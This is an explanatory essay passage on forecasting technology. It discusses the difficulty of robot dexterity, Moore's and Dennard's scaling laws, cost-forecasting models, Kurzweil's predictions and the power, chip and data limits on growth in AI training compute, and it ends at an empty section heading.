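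The chance of failure also grows with each of these steps. If each of the five succeeds 95% of the time, the robot picks up the cup 77% of the time and clears twenty such items without a mistake less than 1% of the time. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, it clears all twenty about 90% of the time. Retrying helps a lot, unless the failed attempt did damage, such as breaking the cup.

### Shakey, the Stanford Cart and Moravec's paradox

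Early mobile robots avoided most of the difficulty of handling objects by not having hands. Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972, rolled around a few rooms and pushed large blocks. Its builders used plain blocks and walls with clear edges to make its camera images easier to interpret. Shakey was slow and often failed, but its route-planning software was successful, and programmers still use one of its methods, the A* search algorithm, in video games and navigation.

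In 1979 Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford University, got the Stanford Cart to cross a room full of chairs on its own. Before each move of about a metre, it took nine pictures and spent 10 to 15 minutes calculating where the obstacles were, so a 20-metre course took about five hours. Outdoors, the shadows moved while the computer was still working, which caused errors.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that computers could play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox.

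His explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made the brain so good at both that people do them without effort or awareness. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because their brains are poorly adapted to it, even though the calculations may be quite simple. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) had made part of this argument much earlier, noting that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million were in human form. He suggested that the main task might be to make a machine as intelligent as a small lizard, even though no lizard can play draughts. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, likewise warned readers of *Fortune* that a colossal job remained, because even the lowest animals can live without human instructions and no computer could.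 So at least some people knew of the difficulty when Simon and Thring made their forecasts.

Moravec also estimated how much computing a robot would need. He compared the retina, which does the first stage of image processing in the eye, with computer programs that did similar work. It handles about a million image points ten times a second, and he allowed 100 computer instructions for each point:

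$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9\ \text{instructions per second}$$

Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina's processing would take about $10^9$ instructions per second, roughly a thousand times what the Stanford Cart's computer managed. Because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina's nerve tissue, he put the whole brain at about $10^{14}$ instructions per second. In 1999 he used such figures to predict robots with the abilities of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040.

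Computing power has grown at least as fast as Moravec expected. In 2025 Nvidia began selling a \$3,500 computer for robots that performs on the order of $10^{15}$ operations a second. These operations are much simpler than Moravec's instructions, so the comparison is loose. But if his estimate is anywhere near right, computing speed was the main thing holding back the Cart and has not held robots back for some years. Robots still do not move around and handle objects as well as a mouse does.

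The paradox is only a pattern that Moravec noticed. A proper test would list human skills, rate how easy people find each one, and count how often the easy ones are harder for machines. Without such a list, people tend to remember the surprising cases. They rarely mention tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as telling red balls from blue ones, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices.

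Several skills don't fit Moravec's account. Recognising faces is an ancient and effortless skill for people, yet software roughly matched them on a standard test in 2014, eleven years before AI systems reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Language evolved relatively recently, so it should have been fairly easy for machines, but they couldn't converse fluently until the 2020s. The availability of examples may better explain the order in which machines acquired these skills. The internet contained billions of photographs and trillions of words, but hardly any recordings of the forces in a hand as it picks up a cup. Movement may be hard for today's machines partly because they have few examples to learn from.

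### Learning to move from examples

Programmers used to write separate software for each step of a task. Most researchers now train a neural network that takes in camera images and produces movements directly. A person operates the robot by remote control, a computer records the images and the movements, and the network learns to predict what the person would do next.

The weakness of this method is that mistakes build up. Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $T$ steps. A mistake can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, and in the worst case everything afterwards goes wrong too. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University showed in 2010 that the cost can then grow with the square of the task's length. The expected number of bad steps is up to roughly

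$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T - t) \approx \frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}$$

At 50 steps a second, a ten-second movement has 500 steps. If a robot makes one mistake per thousand steps and does not recover, it averages about 125 bad steps per movement, compared with half a step if it always recovered at once. Researchers reduce the problem by training on demonstrations of recovery and by having the network output a short burst of movements at a time, which leaves fewer decisions to get wrong. In 2023 a group led from Stanford used such bursts to teach a pair of cheap robot arms tasks such as putting a battery into a remote control. With about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, the arms succeeded 80 to 90% of the time, but the researchers trained and tested them on the same objects in the same place.

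The other main source of experience is simulation. A computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once, varying friction, weight and the shape of the ground so that what they learn also works on real robots. This has been very successful for walking. In 2022 researchers at ETH Zurich reported that a four-legged robot trained this way had hiked up a mountain trail in about the recommended time posted for human hikers. Simulation has worked less well for hands, because simulators don't model soft materials well, or several fingers touching an object at once. In 2019 a robot hand that OpenAI had trained in simulation completed the moves needed to solve a Rubik's cube in 60% of attempts with moderately scrambled cubes and 20% with the hardest ones.

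Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that the data for robots falls short of the data for language models by about 100,000 years. The figure is the time a person would need to read a large model's training text. For 13.5 trillion words at 238 words a minute, without any breaks, it comes to

$$\frac{13.5 \times 10^{12}}{238 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365} \approx 108{,}000\ \text{years}$$

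Generalist AI, a robotics company, said in November 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of data on people and machines handling objects.

An hour of reading and an hour of movement are not really equivalent, since video and joint positions hold far more information than text, though much of it is repetitive. Nobody has shown that robots need as many examples as language models do. The gap would also close quickly if robots became common. A thousand robots working day and night would take a century to gather 100,000 years of experience, but 100,000 robots would take one year. But hardly anyone will buy 100,000 robots before they are useful. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for some paid job, then learning from the data they collect there. He has a stake in this idea because he co-founded a company that applies it to parcel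 sorting, but self-driving cars also got much of their data this way.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in a September 2025 essay that today's humanoid robots (robots with roughly human bodies) will not learn dexterity because companies are collecting the wrong data. Several leading companies train the robots mainly on video of people at work, which doesn't record what people feel. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and Brooks describes an experiment in which Johansson's laboratory numbed a person's fingertips. Picking up and lighting a match then took about four times as long, although the person could still see normally.

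He adds that machine learning has never worked on raw data alone. Speech recognition, for example, benefited from decades of engineering that had identified which parts of a sound matter to a listener. Engineers have no comparable tradition for recording or transmitting touch. In January 2026 he predicted that deployed robots would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

The main evidence against Brooks comes from remote control. In 2008 a person remotely operating Stanford's PR1 robot tidied a living room with its simple grippers. Operators today fold shirts and tie shoelaces through robot arms, usually with little or no sense of touch. If a person can do a task through a robot using only its cameras, then the cameras and arms are good enough for that task, and only the control is missing. This doesn't refute Brooks completely, because operators are slow and know from a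 lifetime of experience how objects feel. But it suggests that the lack of touch limits speed and delicate work more than it limits most tidying.

Research on robot learning also gives his critics some support. In 2025 the Toyota Research Institute compared robots in randomised trials in which the testers did not know which software was in use. A model first trained on many different tasks needed three to five times fewer demonstrations to learn a new one. Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the company Physical Intelligence, said in September 2025 that his median estimate for a robot that could run a household was about five years. Neither man is a neutral judge, because Levine sells robot software and Brooks now runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots.

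### Robots in real homes

Several published tests are better evidence of what robots can do than company videos, though they differ too much to show a trend. HomeRobot and OK-Robot both tested whether robots could fetch an object and put it somewhere else. Robot Utility Models tested single actions, such as opening a drawer. Stanford's BEHAVIOR challenge uses long chores in simulated houses.

| Test | Setting | Result |
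|---|---|---|
| HomeRobot (2023) | A real flat, unfamiliar objects | 20% success |
| OK-Robot (2024) | Ten real homes | 58.5%, or 82% in uncluttered rooms |
| Robot Utility Models (2024) | Unfamiliar rooms, five single actions | 74%, or 90% with retries |
| BEHAVIOR challenge (2025) | 50 long simulated chores | Winning score 26%, with credit for partial success |

Success was highest for single actions and lowest for complete chores, as would be expected when each step can fail. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that it had trained a model partly on about 400 hours of robots doing chores in about 100 homes, then tested it in homes not used for training. The robot did better as the training covered more homes, and with about 100 it did roughly as well as a version trained in the test homes, though it still made many mistakes.

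The first humanoids for sale to households rely partly on people. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, at \$20,000 or \$499 a month, with deliveries to start in 2026. For jobs that NEO can't do alone, the owner can book a 1X employee to operate it remotely. 1X advertises this option, whereas the operator in 1966 was hidden. The owner has to let a stranger look around the house through the robot's cameras. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO before the launch, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything it did. It took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

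Sales of humanoids are small but growing fast. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, mostly by Chinese companies. Many went to laboratories, exhibitions and centres that collect training data. Manufacturers usually claim one to four hours of battery life. That would be a nuisance in a warehouse, but a robot at home can recharge between jobs. Some humanoids have been used in factories. The company Figure says its robots spent much of 2025 loading sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, a job similar to the first Unimate's.

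By comparison, people bought about 20 million robot vacuum cleaners in 2024. Scientific American credits Asimov with foreseeing single-purpose machines of this kind, and they are why Hall could rate home robots so highly. A vacuum cleaner works on a flat floor, can bump into furniture without harm, and does not have to pick up anything larger than crumbs. In 2025 the Chinese company Roborock added a small folding arm to one model so that it could move socks out of the way, but reviewers found that it often failed to pick them up.

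### A barrier or a delay

The difficulty of movement seems to be a long delay for household robots rather than a permanent barrier. No known law limits robot movement the way error growth limits weather forecasts or the rocket equation limits rocket speed, and squirrels show that agile movement is possible with a small body and little power. Progress has been slow but real. The Cart moved at 4 metres an hour in 1979, and walking robots now cross ground that wheeled robots can't. People operating robots remotely have shown that existing hardware can do many chores.

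This distinction would have been little help to someone who had planned around Simon's date or Thring's. Each time researchers removed one limit, they found another. Slow computers held back the Cart, then unreliable vision held back its successors, and now the main limits seem to be a shortage of data and a poor sense of touch. A forecaster in 1979 who correctly predicted the growth of computing would still have expected household robots much too early.

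Reliability could take the longest. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the way, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. The general public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 25 years later, when Waymo opened its service in the suburbs of Phoenix. Even then, the service covered only a small area. Household robots may become reliable faster, because researchers now have much better learning methods and a robot that drops a plate does less damage than a car that hits a pedestrian. But in published tests of complete chores in unfamiliar homes, robots had not yet reached a 98% success rate.

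## Why computing kept improving

A bit of information has no fixed weight or size. Computers have stored it as a hole in a card, a magnetised ring about a millimetre across and a tiny charge in a silicon memory cell, and a program gives the same answer with any of them. Engineers could therefore keep making computers out of less material. Household robots and flying cars would still have to carry plates and passengers that weigh about as much as they did in 1960.

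Energy efficiency has improved far more in computing than in aviation. New airliners in 2014 burned about 45% less fuel per passenger-kilometre than new ones in 1968. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), citing earlier measurements, reports that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, which amounts to 40 doublings, or a factor of about a trillion.

### Moore's forecast

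An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, wanted to know how many components a manufacturer should put on each chip to make them as cheap as possible. With too few, most of the money goes on packaging. With too many, a single defect ruins more work. In a simple version of the argument, each chip costs $C$ and each component has a small chance $a$ of spoiling it. A chip with $n$ components then works with probability of about $e^{-an}$, so each working component costs

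$$c(n) = \frac{C}{n\,e^{-an}}$$

This is lowest at $n = 1/a$. Halving the defect rate doubles the best number of components and halves the cost of each.

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) wrote that the cost per component was lowest with 50 components on a circuit, and that this number had doubled roughly every year. He expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 components by 1975. The Computer History Museum's *1965* notes that he extrapolated from only five data points, from 1959 to 1964.

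Five data points are weak evidence for a ten-year forecast, but Moore also looked for obstacles that might stop the trend, which Asimov had not done for his hovering cars. Manufacturers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, so 65,000 components would fit in a quarter of a square inch. Reducing defects needed engineering effort but no new science. Moore thought manufacturers could also remove the heat from tens of thousands of components on one chip, because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component, and because smaller components can run faster on the same power per unit of area.

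In 1975 Moore lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell chip of 2024 had 208 billion, on two joined pieces of silicon. That is about 26 doublings in 53 years, almost exactly the rate he gave.

### Dennard scaling

Nine years later, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) turned Moore's point about heat into a precise rule in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls a current. If an engineer divides every dimension and voltage by the same number $\kappa$, and adjusts the silicon's impurities to match, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, so the smaller device behaves as before.

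The energy used each time the transistor switches is proportional to $CV^2$, where $V$ is the voltage and $C$ is the capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise the voltage). Both fall by a factor of $\kappa$, so the energy falls by $\kappa^3$. The chip has $\kappa^2$ times as many transistors in the same area, and each switches $\kappa$ times as often. The power per unit of area is therefore unchanged:

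$$\frac{P}{A} \propto \kappa^2 \times \kappa \times \frac{1}{\kappa^3} = 1$$

With $\kappa = 1.4$, a typical step from one generation of chips to the next, a manufacturer got twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast, for the same power and about the same price per chip. Dennard and his colleagues at IBM built transistors at a fifth of the usual scale whose currents closely matched the rule.

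For about thirty years, a smaller transistor was better in almost every way that customers cared about. Improvements in other technologies usually came with a trade-off. Concorde was faster than a 747 but burned far more fuel per seat, and small rotors let a flying car fit in a driveway but increased the power it needed to hover.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that Dennard scaling was necessary for Moore's law but not sufficient. Somebody also had to pay for each new generation of factories. Albright suggests that falling costs keep a trend going by letting more people experiment, which fits the history of chips well. As chips got cheaper, people found so many new uses for them that total spending rose, to more than \$600 billion in 2024. But a growing market can't be the whole explanation, because airlines had one too and their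 aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960.

### How far away the physical limit was

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, another IBM physicist, argued that erasing one bit must release at least

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

as heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, drew about 150 kilowatts and did 5,000 additions a second, or 30 joules for each. Adding two ten-digit numbers might erase some 33 bits, so Landauer's limit for the job is about $10^{-19}$ joules. The early computer engineers had room to improve by a factor of more than $10^{20}$. A petrol engine already turns at least a quarter of its fuel's energy into motion, so no better engine can cut fuel use by more than a factor of four.

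Much of that room has gone, but not all. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts the energy needed to switch one logic gate (a few transistors that carry out a single logical step) at between $10^{-16}$ and $10^{-13}$ joules, which is at least 35,000 times Landauer's limit. Closing the gap would take 15 to 25 more doublings, or about 24 to 39 years at the historical rate. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* similarly estimated that the trend would reach the limit in 15 to 60 years. It will probably take longer, because efficiency has doubled only about every two and a half years since 2000. Computers that never erase information could in principle avoid the limit, though nobody has built a practical one.

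Switching is also no longer the main use of energy in many calculations. According to the same table of energy use, fetching a 16-bit number from a separate memory chip takes about 80 picojoules, roughly 500 times as much as doing one arithmetic operation on it.

### The end of Dennard scaling

Heat eventually limited improvements in computing, and it had nearly done so in the early 1980s. The usual kinds of circuit then drew power constantly, and chips were starting to get too hot. Designers switched to a type called CMOS, which draws significant power only when a gate changes state. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the switch cut the power needed for a computation by a factor of more than 30.

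CMOS had a limit of its own, which Dennard and colleagues had pointed out in 1974. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier. The leakage depends on the threshold voltage $V_t$, at which the transistor turns on:

$$I_{\text{off}} \approx I_0 \times 10^{-V_t / 0.1}$$

with $V_t$ in volts. Designers had to lower the threshold along with the other voltages, and each tenth of a volt multiplied the leakage by ten. At the original 0.8 volts the leakage was negligible. At 0.3 volts it was 100,000 times larger. Shrinking the transistor didn't help, because the electrons' energy depends on the temperature.

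By about 2004 leakage was a noticeable share of a chip's power, and designers largely stopped lowering the voltage. The energy per switch then fell by only a factor of $\kappa$ per generation instead of $\kappa^3$. Twice as many transistors at the same clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes each second) now needed 1.4 times the power, and also raising the clock speed as before would have doubled the power. Processors already used close to 130 watts, which the National Research Council considered the limit for air cooling.

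Designers had also used up their power margin by raising clock speeds faster than better transistors alone would have allowed. Intel's main processor in the early 2000s was the Pentium 4, and in 1989 it had introduced the 486. The National Research Council cites an estimate that, if both had used the same transistors, the Pentium 4 would have been about six times as fast as the 486 but would have drawn 23 times the power.

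Intel forecast the growth in transistor counts more accurately than the growth in clock speeds. In 1989 its engineers extrapolated from twenty years of data and predicted that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors. The Pentium 4 came out that year with 42 million. In 2002 Intel was talking about "the 10 GHz space", AnandTech later recalled, but it dropped the idea in favour of putting several processors on one chip. A writer in ACM Queue warned in October 2003 that following the trend blindly would make chips' power consumption "prohibitively large". By then Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.2 gigahertz and drew about 75 watts.

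Clock speeds doubled about every two years between 1990 and 2004. If that had continued, a processor in 2024 would have run at nearly 4,000 gigahertz. The fastest desktop chips reached about 6 gigahertz, and only in short bursts. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* found that a 2014 Intel chip had only a marginally higher clock speed than a 2004 Pentium 4, but could do far more work because it had four processors.

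Adding processors helps only with work that a programmer can divide between them. If a fraction $p$ of a job can run in parallel on $n$ processors, the job speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/n}$$

If 95% of a job can run in parallel, 100 processors make it about 17 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster. Most office software gained little from extra processors, but graphics and the neural networks used in AI gained a lot because nearly all of their arithmetic can run in parallel.

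Continued improvement also required more power, researchers and money. Nvidia's main data-centre chip of 2017 drew 300 watts, and its 2024 successor drew about 1,000. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that sustaining Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A leading-edge factory now costs \$20 billion or more, and some industry figures suggest that the cost of a single transistor has hardly fallen since about 2012. So the claim that Moore's law continued is true of the number of transistors on a chip but much less true of speed and price.

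### Personal computers, the internet and the Picturephone

Predictions about computing scored well, but a hit rate doesn't count what forecasters failed to predict. Wang notes that the writers in *Popular Mechanics* did not foresee mobile phones, the internet or modern software. Asimov's stories of the 1950s featured Multivac, a single giant computer that answered questions for a whole country. This was a natural guess when computers filled rooms, but as computing became cheaper, it spread to many small machines.

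Moore did better than most. His 1965 article mentions home computers, "or at least terminals connected to a central computer", and portable communications equipment. But he later recalled that when an engineer proposed in the 1970s that Intel build a home computer, the only use anyone could think of was storing recipes, and he turned the idea down. Predicting the cost of components better than almost anyone gave him very little insight into what people would do with them.

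AT&T made the opposite mistake with the Picturephone, a telephone with a camera and a small screen. The device worked, and visitors to the 1964 World's Fair could try it. That June the company opened public booths in New York, Washington and Chicago. A three-minute call cost \$16 to \$27, or roughly \$170 to \$280 in today's money, and hardly anyone used them. In 1970 AT&T began a service for offices in Pittsburgh at \$160 a month, including half an hour of calls. It expected to have 100,000 sets in use by 1975, but it never had 500 subscribers even in Chicago, its most successful city.

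Much of the price came from the network, because a long-distance video call took up about as much capacity as a hundred ordinary calls. Apart from the price, demand was weak because subscribers could make video calls only to each other. Somebody who joined in Chicago could see a few hundred people, while an ordinary telephone reached more than 100 million. A lower price would have brought in more subscribers and made the service more useful, but AT&T would have lost money on every early customer.

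In 1992 AT&T tried again with a \$1,500 video telephone that used ordinary lines, which removed most of the network cost. It also sold poorly. The picture was small and jerky, and the buyer still had to know somebody else who owned one. Video calls became common only after 2005, when people could make them at no extra charge on computers and phones they had bought for other reasons. Cheap chips that compressed the picture made this possible. The engineers of 1964 had been right about the technology, but customers adopted it about four decades later than the company expected.

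### Testing extrapolation on many technologies

One successful trend and one failed trend can't show whether extrapolation works in general. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested it on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. The study fitted a formula to the data up to some past year, forecast the later costs and measured the errors.

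They compared several formulas. The generalised form of Moore's law has cost falling at a constant rate over time. The other leading candidate, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, is the learning curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total quantity ever made doubles. If $p$ is the unit cost, $t$ is time and $x$ is total production, then

$$\text{Moore: } p = p_0 e^{-at}, \qquad \text{Wright: } p = b\,x^{-w}$$

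Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's was close behind because production of most of these technologies also grew exponentially. If $x$ grows as $e^{gt}$, the two formulas describe the same curve, with $w = a/g$. For solar panels, costs fell by about 10% a year and production doubled about every three years, which is the same as a 26% fall in cost with each doubling of production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later confirmed that Wright's law does only slightly better, and found that when one formula is badly wrong, the other usually is too, in the same direction.

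If production suddenly speeds up or slows down, Wright's law predicts that the fall in costs will too, while Moore's law predicts that costs will keep falling at the same rate. The difference matters because, if Wright's law is right, a government could bring costs down faster by increasing production. These data can't show which law is right, because they include too few technologies whose production did not grow steadily. Even a good fit to Wright's law doesn't prove that making more of something makes it cheaper, because lower prices also lead people to buy more.

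### How fast the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wrong such a forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount $\mu$ plus a random shock with standard deviation $K$, and the shocks never wear off. If a forecaster estimates the drift from $m$ years of changes and looks $\tau$ years ahead, the expected squared error, measured in units of $K^2$, is

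$$\Xi(\tau) = \frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The $\tau$ term in the bracket comes from shocks that accumulate over the forecast period, and the $\tau^2/m$ term comes from misjudging the trend. The second term grows faster as the forecast reaches further ahead, but a longer record reduces it.

Solar panels make a good example. In 2013 a panel cost 82 cents per watt of capacity, with $\mu = -0.10$, $K = 0.15$ and 33 years of data. The central forecast for 2024, eleven years ahead, is

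$$0.82 \times e^{-0.10 \times 11} \approx \$0.27$$

The formula gives $\Xi \approx 15.6$, so the typical error in the logarithm is $0.15 \times \sqrt{15.6} \approx 0.59$. This is a factor of 1.8 in either direction, or a range of 15 to 49 cents. The factor would be 3.5 with only 5 years of data, and 2.6 with 33 years of data but a forecast of 22 years.

Real errors were larger than this. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and Farmer and Lafond found that allowing for this roughly doubles the expected squared error. With their correction, the solar range widens to 12 to 61 cents, and the 95% range runs from about 5 cents to \$1.35. By the end of 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for about 10 cents a watt, or 8 cents in 2013 money. The forecast correctly predicted that prices would fall, and the outcome was inside the 95% range, but panels cost less than a third of the central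 estimate.

Across all the technologies, however, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast when the forecasts looked more than eleven years ahead, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

Both studies used whatever data were available. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken figures for cost and production, which ruled out the nuclear aircraft and any other product that never reached the market. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the costs had not clearly fallen. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year in their data. Dropping them made sense in a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in 1955 could not have known that nuclear power would be among them. The results are good evidence that a measured cost that has fallen steadily for decades will probably keep falling for another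 ten years or so, but much weaker evidence about a technology with no such record.

### Kurzweil's method

Ray Kurzweil bases many of his predictions on computing trends. He accepts that any one technology eventually levels off, but argues that a new one then takes over. The history of computing supports this up to a point, since relays gave way to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and then to chips. Record travel speeds rose in the same way until no faster engine arrived. Kurzweil also argues that the rate of progress keeps rising.

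In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", Ray Kurzweil predicted that by about 2023, \$1,000 would buy $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain. At the price of a leading graphics card of that time, \$1,000 actually bought 50 to 400 times less, depending on how precise the calculations had to be. He had predicted a rise of about seven powers of ten and was short by roughly two, which is a large miss but far smaller than the error from forecasting no change.

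His predictions about how people would use computers needed extra assumptions, including some about people's preferences, which charts of computing costs don't show. In 1999 he wrote that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Speech recognition became cheap and fairly accurate later than he expected, but most people still type, perhaps because typing is quieter and makes corrections easier.

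Kurzweil's forecast for life expectancy relied even less on measured costs. In the same 2001 essay, he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year annually within a decade. Anyone still alive then could expect to live indefinitely. The actual rate was about 0.3 years per year for the world and 0.2 for the United States, with no sign of acceleration. Life expectancy in the United States was 78.7 years in 2011 and 78.8 in 2019. Much of the world's gain came from preventing early deaths, especially of children, which can add little more once nearly all children survive. Kurzweil expected genetics and computer-designed drugs to become the main source of gains, which was possible, but he took the growth rate from computer chips. Faster computers can help design drugs, but drug trials still have to wait for patients to get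 better or worse.

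## Power, chips, data and money as limits on AI

Companies have made AI models more capable largely by using more computing power to train them. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown about fourfold a year for the largest models, while chips have improved much more slowly. Companies made up the difference by spending more to buy more chips and run them for longer. Anyone who extends this trend needs to work out which input will limit growth first, and when. Most forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s did not do this for the trends they extended.

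### How the inputs fit together

If $N$ chips can each do $F$ operations a second, and they run at a fraction $u$ of full speed for a time $t$, the training compute is

$$C = N F u\,t$$

Meta published the details for Llama 3.1, its largest model of 2024. It used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. Each chip can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and they ran at roughly 40% of that speed, which gives

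$$16{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 6.2 \times 10^{6} \approx 4 \times 10^{25}$$

Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including its share of the cooling and other hardware, so Meta needed 27 megawatts.

Data enters through a second formula. A model has $P$ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learns from $D$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about $6PD$ operations. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the best use of a fixed amount of compute is about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting $P = D/20$ gives

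$$C = 0.3\,D^2$$

so a hundred times as much compute calls for ten times as much data.

Companies can partly replace one input with another. If they are short of power, for example, they can train for longer. This makes the limits less strict than in the first section's power company example.

### Epoch AI's four limits

In August 2024 the research institute Epoch AI examined whether fourfold growth could continue until 2030. The largest models at the time had used about $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so six more years of the trend would give

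$$5 \times 10^{25} \times 4^6 \approx 2 \times 10^{29}$$

or about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates how large a training run each of four limits would allow. It measures the supply of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same amount of computing.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
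| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Latency | not applicable | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

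Latency means unavoidable delay. A model learns from batches of data one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time because signals must pass between chips and through the model's layers in order. Larger batches help only up to a point.

A run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations would be 5,000 times as large as Llama 3.1's. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the extra power needed by a factor of 24:

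$$27\ \text{megawatts} \times \frac{5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \approx 6\ \text{gigawatts}$$

Epoch AI concluded that such a training run would probably be feasible, with power as the first limit and chips as the second. It did not try to determine whether anyone would pay for the run.

### How the estimates have fared

A single campus reached the low end of the forecast power range about four years early. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, not counting cooling. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, has 824. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in spring 2028. These figures are estimates, some based on satellite images of cooling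 equipment, and about one in five is probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

Chip supply has also grown roughly as expected. The 2024 study assumed that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would be 44% faster each year. Together, these would multiply computing power by 1.9 to 2.9 each year. According to Epoch AI, it has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023.

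A training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations would need nearly 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts more than 15 million sold by around the start of 2026. If that total grows 2.5 times a year, it would pass 100 million in early 2028.

But manufacturers still can't supply enough of two things that Epoch AI named in 2024: the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and advanced packaging, the process that joins the two. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expects shortages of both to last for years, according to a November 2026 report quoted in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Supply can still jump, though. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that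 Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

A lack of data has not yet stopped companies from training larger models. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and the Chinese company Alibaba used 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. By the formula above, a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations would need about 800 trillion tokens, more than the roughly 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web. A shortage should therefore appear towards the end of the decade, unless companies find other data. Latency is still a distant limit. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which was above the fourfold trend but thousands of times below the latency limit.

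Companies now publish little about their training runs, and the largest run no longer reliably produces the best model. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it relied more on training after the first stage.

### Doubling the largest site every year

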